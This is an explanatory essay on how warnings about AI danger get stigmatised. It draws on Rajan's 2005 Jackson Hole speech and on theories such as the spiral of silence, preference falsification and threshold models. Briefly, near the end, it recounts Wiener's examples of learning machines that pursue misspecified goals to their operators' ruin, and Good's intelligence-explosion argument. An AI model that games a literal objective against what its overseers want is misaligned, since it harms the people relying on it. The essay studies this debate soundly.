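# The stigma on warning about AI danger, and how taboos on discussing technological risk form

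## What it means to stigmatise a warning

The stigma on warning about AI danger is the loss of standing that people can suffer for saying publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm. People who raised doubts about nuclear power and biotechnology have suffered similar penalties. When the penalty is heavy enough, others who share the worry keep quiet, and people in the field can underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried. Experts also reject many warnings because the warnings are wrong. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these rejections from stigma, so it helps to begin with a case outside AI for which there are surviving transcripts of what each side said.

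### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 central bankers, academics and business economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for the yearly symposium of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, part of the US central bank (the Fed). Alan Greenspan was nearing the end of eighteen years as Fed chairman, and the guests came partly to honour his service, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Foreword* (2005) to the proceedings. Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago finance professor then serving as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was there to review how finance had changed in Greenspan's time.

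Rajan's speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), based its argument on how people in finance are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s bank managers drew a mostly fixed salary, and nervous depositors could withdraw their money, so managers lent cautiously. By 2005 much of the public's money was managed by mutual funds, hedge funds and other investment managers, whose income rose steeply after good returns and fell only mildly after poor ones. Clients also compared each manager with rivals. Rajan thought this encouraged managers to take "tail risk", a small chance of a very large loss, which is easy to hide because in most years the loss doesn't occur. He thought it also encouraged them to herd, since a manager who buys what everyone else is buying cannot do much worse than everyone else.

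One of his examples was a guarantee against a borrower's default. Suppose a fund earns $2 million a year for such a guarantee and has a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay out $300 million. The fund loses $1 million a year on average, but it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a payout. The guarantee is tempting because the manager looks brilliant during those years.

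In earlier crises, such as 1998, banks had been stable enough to lend when markets seized up. Rajan doubted that they could do so again. They had sold off many ordinary loans but kept the slice that takes the first losses, and his charts showed US bank earnings becoming more volatile over twenty years. Banks also now needed markets to work smoothly so that they could hedge their own positions. He concluded that the changes might have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and added that nobody would know how serious the worry was until something tested the system.

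His remedies were modest. Supervisors might look beyond banks to hedge funds, and investment managers might have to keep, say, 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after leaving. He conceded that this would not always work, since the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had held large stakes in it. He said more than once that financial change had made society better off, and in the abstract of the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he described his policies as market-friendly.

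### What the audience replied

Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, spoke first. His *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) called the paper "interesting and stimulating" and then disagreed with most of it. He said that individual investors might be carrying more risk without the whole system becoming more fragile, because new instruments spread risk to those willing to bear it. He pointed out that credit had kept flowing between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices plunged and defaults rose. Japan, he added, had kept the bank-centred finance that Rajan considered safer, and had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial economy in fifteen years. On pay, he argued that the firms employing fund managers were in business for the long term and had their own reasons to discipline them. When Congress tried to restrain executive pay through the tax code in 1993, he said, companies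 switched to stock options, which caused other problems.

The second commentator, the economist Hyun Song Shin, agreed with Rajan's diagnosis. Shin (2005), in *Commentary*, compared markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians all adjusted to the movement at the same moment, which made the swaying worse. Engineers later found that the trouble started at about 160 people, with no outward sign of it below that number. Shin said that banks that all sell when prices fall could behave the same way, and that nobody knew where the threshold lay. He still called Rajan's pay proposal a non-starter for the time being, because there was no political will for it and a country that acted alone would weaken its own financial industry.

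Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was blunter. In the open session, recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005), he called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" (after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s) and "largely misguided". He drew an analogy with travel, saying that people once moved about under their own power and now rely on airlines and railways. They have grown complacent about safety, whole industries depend on hubs such as O'Hare airport, and the worst accidents are far bigger, yet almost everyone, he argued, would call the change an improvement.

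In *Fault Lines* (2010), Rajan recalled feeling like an early Christian among half-starved lions, though he admitted that this was a slight exaggeration and that there were "a few notable exceptions" among the critics. The financial crisis began two years after the speech. In 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he had made a mistake in trusting banks' self-interest, an admission quoted in *Blind Oracle* (2014). Kohn apologised at a British parliamentary hearing on his appointment to a Bank of England committee, as reported in Central Banking's *Kohn apologises for financial crisis*. In the Financial Times's May 2011 account of the hearing, reproduced by IDEAs, a network of development economists, Kohn put most of the blame on the private sector but agreed that "the cops weren't on the beat". Rajan himself said in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009) that he had thought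 a crisis possible but had never expected one so severe.

### Stigma, taboo, self-censorship and suppression

A stigma lowers a person's standing for holding or voicing a view, whatever the quality of the argument. Plain disagreement disputes the claim without discrediting the speaker. Kohn was disagreeing when he said that he did not find the case for regulating pay convincing. If he had said that no serious economist would write such a paper, he would have been trying to stigmatise the view.

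A taboo is a shared, mostly unwritten rule that a subject should not be raised. It can hold for some speakers and not for others. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan recalled that after Greenspan spoke in the 1990s of "irrational exuberance" in the stock market, members of Congress and others asked what business a central banker had talking about share prices. Greenspan, as Rajan tells it, then decided to keep quiet. If so, that was self-censorship, which means withholding a view one still holds because of the expected social or professional consequences. Someone who has changed their mind, or who stays silent to protect a confidence, is not self-censoring. Rajan was guessing at Greenspan's motives, however, and Kohn told the 2005 audience that Greenspan had often voiced concern about complacent markets, including in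 his latest testimony to Congress.

Suppression of dissent goes further. Instead of answering what a person said, someone with power over their job, funding or publications uses that power against them for saying it. Nobody did this to Rajan, and his subject was hardly taboo at Jackson Hole, where the host bank had commissioned his paper and given it a session. It is less clear whether he was stigmatised.

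### Three tests, and how Rajan's case comes out

Later retellings tend to simplify the episode. *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (The Week, 2026) describes an elite crowd dismissing the naysayer because times are too good. Three questions allow a more careful reading of this or any other case: whether the response addresses the argument, whether the speaker is penalised regardless of the argument's quality, and whether people say something different in private.

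Kohn's response addressed Rajan's argument. He discussed both the diagnosis and the remedy, and gave evidence that a listener could check. But his answer was incomplete. Rajan had already pointed out in the speech that a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit. He had also explained why investors might fail to restrain their managers, since a manager who follows the herd into disaster can blame the general crash and find another job. On that second point, Kohn mostly restated his confidence in private discipline. Still, neither the weakness of his reply nor his being wrong about the coming crisis means that he stigmatised anyone.

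Summers is harder to classify, because he used a label and an argument together. Calling a premise Luddite places its author among people who fear machines. But his transport analogy is a real argument, even if it doesn't answer Rajan, who had agreed that the system was better overall and was asking about the size of the accidents.

Rajan suffered little identifiable harm for giving the speech. He stayed at the IMF until the end of 2006 and then returned to Chicago, and he was running India's central bank when Wallace profiled him for the IMF's magazine in *Finder of Financial Fault Lines* (2015). But as an IMF chief economist with a Chicago professorship to go back to, he was about the best-protected person who could have given that speech, so his career is almost no evidence of what would have happened to a junior Fed economist who gave it.

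Some of the hostility also seems to have had little to do with the quality of the argument. Rajan attributed it partly to being "off message" at a celebration and partly to defensive regulators, who could read the paper as an accusation that they had not been doing their job. A January 2009 Wall Street Journal article by Justin Lahart, excerpted in the blog post *Someone Else Who Got It Right* (2009), described an "all-or-nothing orthodoxy" in which one was either for free markets or against them. A market-friendly proposal for regulation fit neither position.

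The question about cost is hardest to answer where reputation is involved. Rajan wrote in *Fault Lines* that people often dismissed critics of the boom as Cassandras or "permabears", forecasters who predict a downturn for so long that they must eventually be right. Some of that dismissal is reasonable, because a forecaster who has predicted a crash every year for a decade deserves less trust. It becomes stigma when people apply the label to someone without such a record, or use it to avoid addressing the argument. Even the record can mislead when disasters are rare. Someone who correctly warned about the guarantee in the example above would still have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing ten years pass without a payout.

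The evidence on private opinion is the most suggestive but also the weakest. Rajan told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that during the coffee break after his talk, two people from the private sector said to two powerful central bankers, "You guys have to stop us." The central bankers answered that the firms could take care of it themselves. At a conference in late 2006 or early 2007, he asked a group of risk managers whether they were worried, and nobody responded. During the break, one of them told him that their employers had fired anyone who was worried.

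If the risk manager was right, that was suppression, and the silence in the room was self-censorship. But this is Rajan's memory of unnamed people, more than a decade later and after events had largely borne him out, and nobody has established why those employees lost their jobs. Rajan also recalled Kohn promising, in effect, that the Fed would repair the damage after a collapse, but the text of Kohn's reply is more cautious. Kohn said that monetary policy might cushion a market crisis more readily than a banking one.

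The officials seem to have meant what they said at Jackson Hole, since they accepted a similarly calm assessment in their own meetings. In an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2020), Kohn described a briefing to the Fed's interest-rate committee around mid-2005. It assumed that house prices were 20 per cent too high and concluded that a fall would bring a recession, though not a serious one, because banks were profitable and well capitalised.

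So the reception looks mostly like strong disagreement, with some stigma mixed in. The evidence of silence is better for bankers and risk managers, who had much more to lose than Rajan did.

### What AI warnings claim

Warnings about AI differ in what they predict. Some concern misuse, such as people using AI systems to break into computer networks or to get help making a biological weapon. Others concern loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended and that their developers will be unable to correct them or switch them off. Some researchers believe that either could end in human extinction. Existential risk is a broader term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it also covers a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. People in the field often sum up their view as a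 p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale. The figure is imprecise, because two people who both say 10 per cent may have different outcomes and time spans in mind, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Rajan could at least point to the market crises of 1987 and 1998. Without such precedents, sceptics have a legitimate reason to ask for more than a number, which makes stigma harder to detect in AI than in finance.

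### From a warning to silence

When stigma takes hold, it can affect more than the person who spoke. Someone warns that a technology may be dangerous, and colleagues, employers or officials penalise them, by anything from joking about them to firing them. Others who share the worry see this and say nothing. Their silence makes the worry seem less common than it is, a misperception that social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. This misperception quiets still more people, in what is known as a spiral of silence. Oversight weakens, because legislators, regulators and funders who hear little concern from experts see little reason to write rules or pay for safety research.

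None of these steps is automatic. Shin publicly defended Rajan's diagnosis in the same session in which Kohn had rejected it. Sometimes the process also reverses, when an accident or a few prominent speakers make the worry respectable. It took a financial crisis to make Rajan's warning respectable, and even then the headline of Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009) called him a doomsayer while granting that he had been right.

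## How private doubt becomes public silence

Nobody answered when Rajan asked the risk managers whether they were worried. Some may have had no worries. Others may have feared their employers, or seen that everyone else was quiet and concluded that they alone were worried. Social scientists have modelled each of these situations, and the models differ on how much doubt a silent group is likely to have and what would lead people to express it.

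### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist and pollster, developed the theory of the spiral of silence after a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. The two main parties were level in voting intentions while expectations about who would win swung sharply, according to AURA Lab's online reference entry *spiral of silence*. She attributed the gap to a change in how people perceived the climate of opinion, and published the theory in 1974.

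Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022), in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks*, explain that because people fear social isolation, they watch the news media and those around them for signs of which opinions are common. People who think most others share their view speak freely, while those who think they are outnumbered go quiet or disguise their opinions. Their silence makes the opposing view look more common, so a few more people who disagree with it go quiet. This can happen even if the silent side was not a minority at the start.

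Noelle-Neumann's main evidence came from a survey question known as the train test. She asked people whether they would discuss a contentious issue with a stranger on a long train ride. Those who felt their side was dominant were far more willing to do so.

Critics have questioned several of the steps. As Eilders and colleagues recount, some doubt that everyone fears isolation equally, and others doubt that people can sense how opinion is distributed across a whole society. People do seem to form an impression of public opinion, but perhaps from very little evidence. *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?* (Zerback and Fawzi, 2016) reports an experiment in which a fairly small number of online comments considerably changed how much public support readers thought there was for evicting violent immigrants. If researchers judge opinion in their own field the same way, a few scornful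 posts could make a worry about AI look rarer than it is, and a few alarmed ones could make it look more common.

### Pluralistic ignorance

The spiral depends on fear of isolation, but pluralistic ignorance, or misjudging what most of one's group thinks, can arise without that fear. The psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. A standard example is drinking at American universities, where many students are privately uneasy about how much their friends drink. They see the drinking but not the unease, so each assumes the others are more comfortable with it.

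The mistake is to take other people's behaviour as sincere while knowing that one's own is partly for show. An AI researcher with doubts might say nothing at a planning meeting because the evidence seems incomplete, and take colleagues' silence as confidence. If everyone does this, they will all leave thinking they were the only one with doubts. Telling them what the others thought might be enough to start a conversation, but it would help less if they rightly expected to lose their jobs for speaking up.

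People can also overestimate how many others share their view, which is called the false consensus effect. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, a May 2026 study, contrasts this effect with pluralistic ignorance. Someone who spends most of the week with people who worry about AI is at some risk of it. So when a person who has warned about AI says that many colleagues privately agree, that could be inside knowledge or false consensus.

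### Preference falsification

People can hide an opinion by censoring themselves or, more actively, by stating one they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. A risk manager under such pressure might tell clients that the firm's positions are safe while believing the opposite. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many of the revolutionaries.

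Three things might matter to someone who is deciding what to say. One is how much they want a particular outcome. The others are what the statement will do to their reputation and what it costs them to say something they do not believe. Kuran leaves the outcome out of the calculation, because a single voice has almost no influence on it. A researcher may care a great deal about whether a company builds a dangerous system and still reason that one more signature on a letter won't stop it. That leaves reputation and integrity:

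*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the person's private position on a scale from 0 to 1, *y* is the position they take in public, and *V* is how well off they are as a result. *R* is the reputational benefit of taking position *y*, which grows with the share of people who publicly take that side. *N* is the benefit of integrity, which is greatest when *y* equals *x* and falls as the two move apart.

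In Kuran's setting, 0 means supporting the government and 1 means supporting the opposition. For a research field, 0 can stand for public reassurance and 1 for a public warning, assuming everyone has to pick one. In the simplest case, the reputational benefit of each side equals the share of people on it, and integrity counts as much as reputation. If a share *S* of the field is already warning, a warning is worth *S* + *x* and reassurance is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), so a person warns once *S* is greater than 1 − *x*. Someone fairly worried, with *x* at 0.7, will wait until more than 30 per cent of the field is warning.

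If reputation counts twice as much, as it might for a junior researcher looking for a permanent job, the same person waits for 40 per cent. Even someone who is completely convinced, with *x* at 1, waits for 25 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how two people with identical beliefs can behave differently because one has more to lose.

The model also works in reverse. With equal weights, someone at 0.4, who privately leans towards reassurance, will start issuing warnings once more than 60 per cent of colleagues do. We should therefore expect some people to exaggerate their worry in a university department or company where worry about AI is the respectable position.

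In Kuran's model, integrity helps explain why people don't all switch sides at once. Many of the Shah's supporters in Iran went over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah's position weakened, but some held out at great personal risk. Kuran's explanation is that those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly would have found it hardest to pretend otherwise. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, some more than others. That dislike is one reason they may stop when it becomes safer to be honest.

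### Hiding the reasons as well

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran added a related idea, knowledge falsification. A person who pretends to hold an opinion has to sound convincing, which means hiding the facts that point the other way. Suppose an engineer thinks a safety test is inadequate but publicly supports the product's release. Mentioning the three runs that failed would reveal these doubts, so the engineer talks about the runs that went well, and colleagues don't learn about the doubts or the failures.

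This could do more lasting damage than silence about the opinion alone. Colleagues who never hear about the failed runs may sincerely conclude that the product is safe. People who join later learn the field from what their senior colleagues felt able to say, and Kuran argues that over a generation or so, people can come to believe a position that others first only pretended to hold. An anonymous survey taken at that stage would accurately find little hidden worry, but people's beliefs would still rest on a record with the bad news removed.

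### One hundred researchers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modeled how decisions of this kind add up across a group. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a crowd that might riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many others make it. For instance, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

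A group of 100 researchers might all worry privately about AI but differ in their threshold, the number of others who must speak publicly before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with a threshold of 0 publishes a warning, and the researcher with a threshold of 1 sees it and joins in. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

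If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the researcher whose threshold is 1, the first researcher still publishes the warning, but nobody joins. Two colleagues would each need two speakers, and everyone else would need more. The other 99 therefore stay silent, though they are as worried as before.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) add a more extreme case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. All 100 people have a threshold of 1, so each would speak if one colleague did. Because nobody will go first, they all stay quiet.

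| Thresholds of the 100 researchers | Average threshold | Number who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

The group most eager to speak stays completely silent. Granovetter gives a rule for finding where a group will stop. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have spoken by time *t*, and *F*(*r*) the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second row of the table, it stops after one person has spoken, because only that person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

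He also imagined that newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. A journalist writing about the researchers could easily make the same mistake, describing a field in revolt or a crank whose colleagues know better.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Silence is still some evidence about belief, though the table might suggest otherwise, and another of Granovetter's calculations gives a rough idea of how much. He considered groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of such groups contain nobody willing to go first. In roughly another 14 per cent, one person is willing to go first but nobody will go second. So at most one person acts in about half the groups, although all of them come from the same population.

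Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that everyone in a field is worried, with thresholds like these, or that nobody is. Silence is certain if nobody is worried, while silence or a single voice occurs about half the time if everyone is. An outsider who hears almost nothing should therefore become modestly more confident that nobody is worried, moving from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. Silence cannot support a claim that most of a field is secretly alarmed. That claim needs other evidence, such as anonymous surveys of AI researchers.

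The same arithmetic explains why reversals look sudden. Granovetter modeled a group of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, at most about six people ended up acting until the standard deviation reached about 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. A few people joining or leaving could push a group past that point without anyone noticing a change of mood.

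Kuran describes the Iranian revolution as this kind of surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Khomeini predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December 1978, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applies the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

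Such events look inevitable afterwards, because people who kept quiet can safely describe the doubts they had. Some people who had no doubts also have a reason to invent them.

Granovetter's example is also more fragile than real groups are likely to be, because it assumes that people always act at exactly their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability, so that people sometimes act a little early or a little late. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because somebody usually acted early enough to fill a gap in the thresholds. Chance could also supply a first speaker in groups that otherwise had none. This makes a long silence somewhat better evidence of indifference than the table implies, since in a field full of people close to speaking, somebody would probably speak sooner or later. The argument is weaker where employers punish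 the first person who speaks, because colleagues who see that happen may raise their own thresholds.

It also matters who has spoken. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people have acted, which is just short of the threshold. But if the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have acted, and friends count double, the perceived share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins in. A close colleague's warning or silence may therefore have more influence than a stranger's.

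### How strong the effect is in surveys

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes et al., 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. If half of a group felt supported and half of the group spoke, that correlation would mean that 55 per cent of those who felt supported spoke, compared with 45 per cent of those who didn't. The effect is real but small, and it was no weaker online than offline.

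The largest silencing effect, a correlation of 0.34, appeared when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. In the same simple case, that would be 67 per cent against 33. Noelle-Neumann had expected the anonymous public, as people see it through the mass media, to matter most. Eilders and colleagues suggest that it may not because, although strangers may disapprove more often, people have less to lose if strangers think badly of them. Colleagues at an AI laboratory probably fall somewhere in between, since they are not family but can affect a person's next job. This is an inference, because the pooled studies concern political opinions, not technical judgements at work.

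Evidence that people stay quiet when they feel outnumbered doesn't show why they do. In a Pew Research Center (2014) survey about Edward Snowden's leaks on government surveillance, Americans who thought their friends and followers on social media disagreed with them were less likely to say they would discuss the subject, both online and with friends, neighbours or co-workers. Pew did not ask for their reasons. Lee Rainie of Pew noted that fear of criticism was the traditional explanation, and suggested that social media users might instead be more aware of how divided their contacts were.

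Most of this research also measures people only once, so it cannot show whether silence builds over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, pointed out that few studies had followed people over time. He used three rounds of a survey about unemployment to compare changes in the perceived climate of opinion with changes in willingness to speak, and found support for the theory's claim that the process unfolds over time. The evidence that people hesitate when they feel outnumbered is still stronger than the evidence that their hesitation builds into general silence.

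### Misjudged opinion on climate and AI

Researchers have measured misjudged opinion most thoroughly on climate change. A survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight it, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do the same. According to Powdthavee and Geiger's summary in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), 69 per cent were willing, but people believed that only 43 per cent were. Expertise does not seem to help, since policymakers put the worldwide figure at 37 per cent, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*.

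Politicians matter particularly because they act on what they think voters will accept. For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues emailed 6,074 German politicians and received 1,599 replies, some possibly from staff. The respondents underestimated public acceptance of climate taxes and laws more than the public itself did, but their estimates for information campaigns were about right.

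Sevincer and colleagues compared the politicians' average guess of how many Germans would give up 1 per cent of their income with two surveys. The guess was 29 percentage points below the figure from an online sample and 56 points below the figure from the German part of the 125-country survey, which interviewers had conducted by telephone. The two supposedly representative samples therefore differ by about 27 points. People may have told interviewers what sounded generous, or opinion may have shifted between the surveys. Either way, studies of misjudged opinion need a true figure to compare guesses with, and on this question that figure is in doubt.

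Experiments so far do not support the idea that a hidden majority worries about AI, and if anything they point to hidden enthusiasm. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. Those who did so were less inclined to adopt it themselves, partly because they saw it as riskier and partly because they expected less benefit from it.

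The finding is limited as evidence about warnings because it concerns willingness to use AI products, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot while fearing what its successors might do. The participants also weren't a sample of AI researchers, who face different pressures from the general public. But the finding is a good reason not to assume from the climate result that people must also be underestimating concern about AI.

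### Whether correcting the mistake changes anything

If misperception keeps people quiet, publishing the true numbers should help. Kevin Tiede and colleagues at the University of Erfurt tested a version of this idea in five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Milligan (2026) describes the surveys for Carbon Brief in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*.

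In the first survey, participants said whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income to WWF, the conservation charity, and then had the chance to give it. Thirty-seven per cent said yes, and 4 per cent gave. On average, they guessed that 34 per cent of the others had said yes, which was nearly right, and that 23 per cent had given, which was far too high.

The second survey offered participants a chance to join or fund a legal complaint against the German government over its climate policy. In the third, participants did an online task that earned money for WWF and answered questions about eight climate policies and a range of everyday habits. They generally guessed too low when the true share was large and too high when it was small. Tiede attributes this to the ordinary difficulty of estimating proportions, which pulls guesses towards the middle. In the University of Erfurt's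 *New study on climate action published*, he argues that this tendency may explain part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance.

A pull towards the middle can explain only part of the gap, at least if "the middle" means 50 per cent. It could turn a true figure of 69 into a guess of 55, but not into the 43 per cent found across the 125 countries. Even so, the pull could mislead anyone looking for stigma. If a survey found that 80 per cent of AI researchers were worried about some danger, but that they guessed the figure was 65, we could not conclude from the gap alone that anyone had frightened them into silence.

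The last two surveys tested correction directly. Tiede's team told one group that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate, told another that 4 per cent had donated, and gave a third group no figure. Those who heard the 68 per cent figure said they were more willing to give. Those who heard the 4 per cent figure were no more willing to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change than the group given no figure. Neither figure had a clear effect on actual donations.

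That is evidence against the hope that publishing a poll will by itself get people to act, but it is weaker evidence about silence. A donation in an online survey is private and costs money, whereas a public warning costs little money but can damage the speaker's reputation, which is the concern in both the spiral of silence and Kuran's model. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study, told Milligan that visible behaviour such as protesting might influence other people more than private donations do. Tiede said that more time and a free choice of charity might have led more people to give. With only about 4 per cent of people donating, a small effect would also be hard to detect.

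Powdthavee and Geiger call the wider evidence on corrections mixed, and report that they tend to work best where the misperception is large. One of the clearer successes, in Saudi Arabia, involved a behaviour that neighbours could see. Most young married men there privately accepted women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When researchers told them the real figure, they became more likely to help their wives find jobs. In a comparable test for AI, experimenters would tell AI researchers how many of their colleagues share a particular worry, then count how many sign a public statement about it.

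## Ridicule and respectability in AI research before 2023

In Kuran's model, how a warning affects someone's reputation depends on how many colleagues are also giving it. It also matters whether colleagues think the subject belongs in their field. For most of AI's history, many researchers thought that machines escaping human control was a subject for novelists. Some gave good reasons for leaving it alone, but others made jokes, which can keep a subject out of a field without anyone having to argue against it.

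### How scientists draw the line

Philosophers have never agreed on a rule that separates science from everything else, yet journal editors and funding bodies have to make that distinction all the time. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists make it in practice. He used the term "boundary-work" for their efforts to describe science in ways that exclude certain people or questions. Scientists change the description depending on what they are contrasting science with. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of research, stressed the useful facts of science when he contrasted it with religion, and its pure theory when he contrasted it with engineering.

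One of Gieryn's cases is the dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. A critic named Hamilton made the good argument that phrenologists had no agreed scale of measurement. He also challenged their leader, George Combe, to produce a single anatomist who would stake his reputation on the doctrine. Combe answered that anatomists could not judge it fairly, because most had already expressed contempt for it.

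Combe was wrong about skulls, and science lost little when the university refused him a chair. But Hamilton's challenge would have worked just as well against a true theory that anatomists were embarrassed to support. Gieryn thought scientists have several partly true descriptions of science and choose the one that suits their interests. He did not accuse the anatomists of bad faith.

Ridicule is an easy way of doing boundary-work. Someone who calls a worry about AI "science fiction" implies that it comes from people who can't tell films from research, and doesn't have to say which step of the argument fails. The person who raised the worry may need several pages to answer, and listeners learn that agreeing could make them look foolish too. In the simplest version of Kuran's model, a fairly worried researcher waits to warn until 30 per cent of the field is warning. If ridicule lowers the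 value of giving a warning by 0.2, the same researcher waits for 40 per cent.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of terms that critics have used for worries about AI danger and the people who hold them, including "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "AI weenies". Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, and he lists the insults without their context, so readers can't tell which critics also gave an argument.

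He does some boundary-work of his own by calling the most extreme sceptics "deniers", likening AI risk denial to denial of climate change, and discounting the opinions of most AI researchers because they do not specialise in safety. The last point has some merit, since a person can be good at building a system without having studied how it fails. But people mostly choose to specialise in AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so counting only their opinions would settle the question in advance.

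### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on the dangers of machines that learn. The journal *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener started from a checkers program that could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

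Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because it may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt making bottles nobody will buy. In another, a military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points while the country is destroyed. He concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want.

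He also complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, made this argument when he replied in Science four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

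This was a serious reply from someone who knew the machine better than Wiener did. But it doesn't address the bottle factory, which also has no will and ruins its owner by following instructions. Wiener worried about what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, the steps a machine takes towards a goal that its programmer never thought through.

Samuel's tone later changed. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which is blunt but does not insult anyone. In March 1981 he sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, comments on one of Wiener's early papers, which he praised as level-headed. In the drafts that survive, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later warnings, including the Science article, as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He argued that computers had done a great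 deal of good and that the fears had proved largely unjustified, but "paranoid" describes Wiener's state of mind. Wiener had been dead for seventeen years, so the label could not have silenced him, though it might have influenced which of his papers younger readers took seriously.

Wiener was hard to stigmatise because he was famous, *Science* printed his warning, and newspapers reported it. U.S. News & World Report opened its interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, by asking whether it was all "just science fiction", then let him explain why he thought the danger was real. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, part of a project that collects old panics about technology, says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is fair for his prediction of mass unemployment, but less fair for his warning about control, which concerned machines more capable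 than any that existed in his lifetime.

### Good's argument and his dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, went further than Wiener. Good (1959) reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once engineers build a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one. The result would be an "explosion" of capability, leading to either a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

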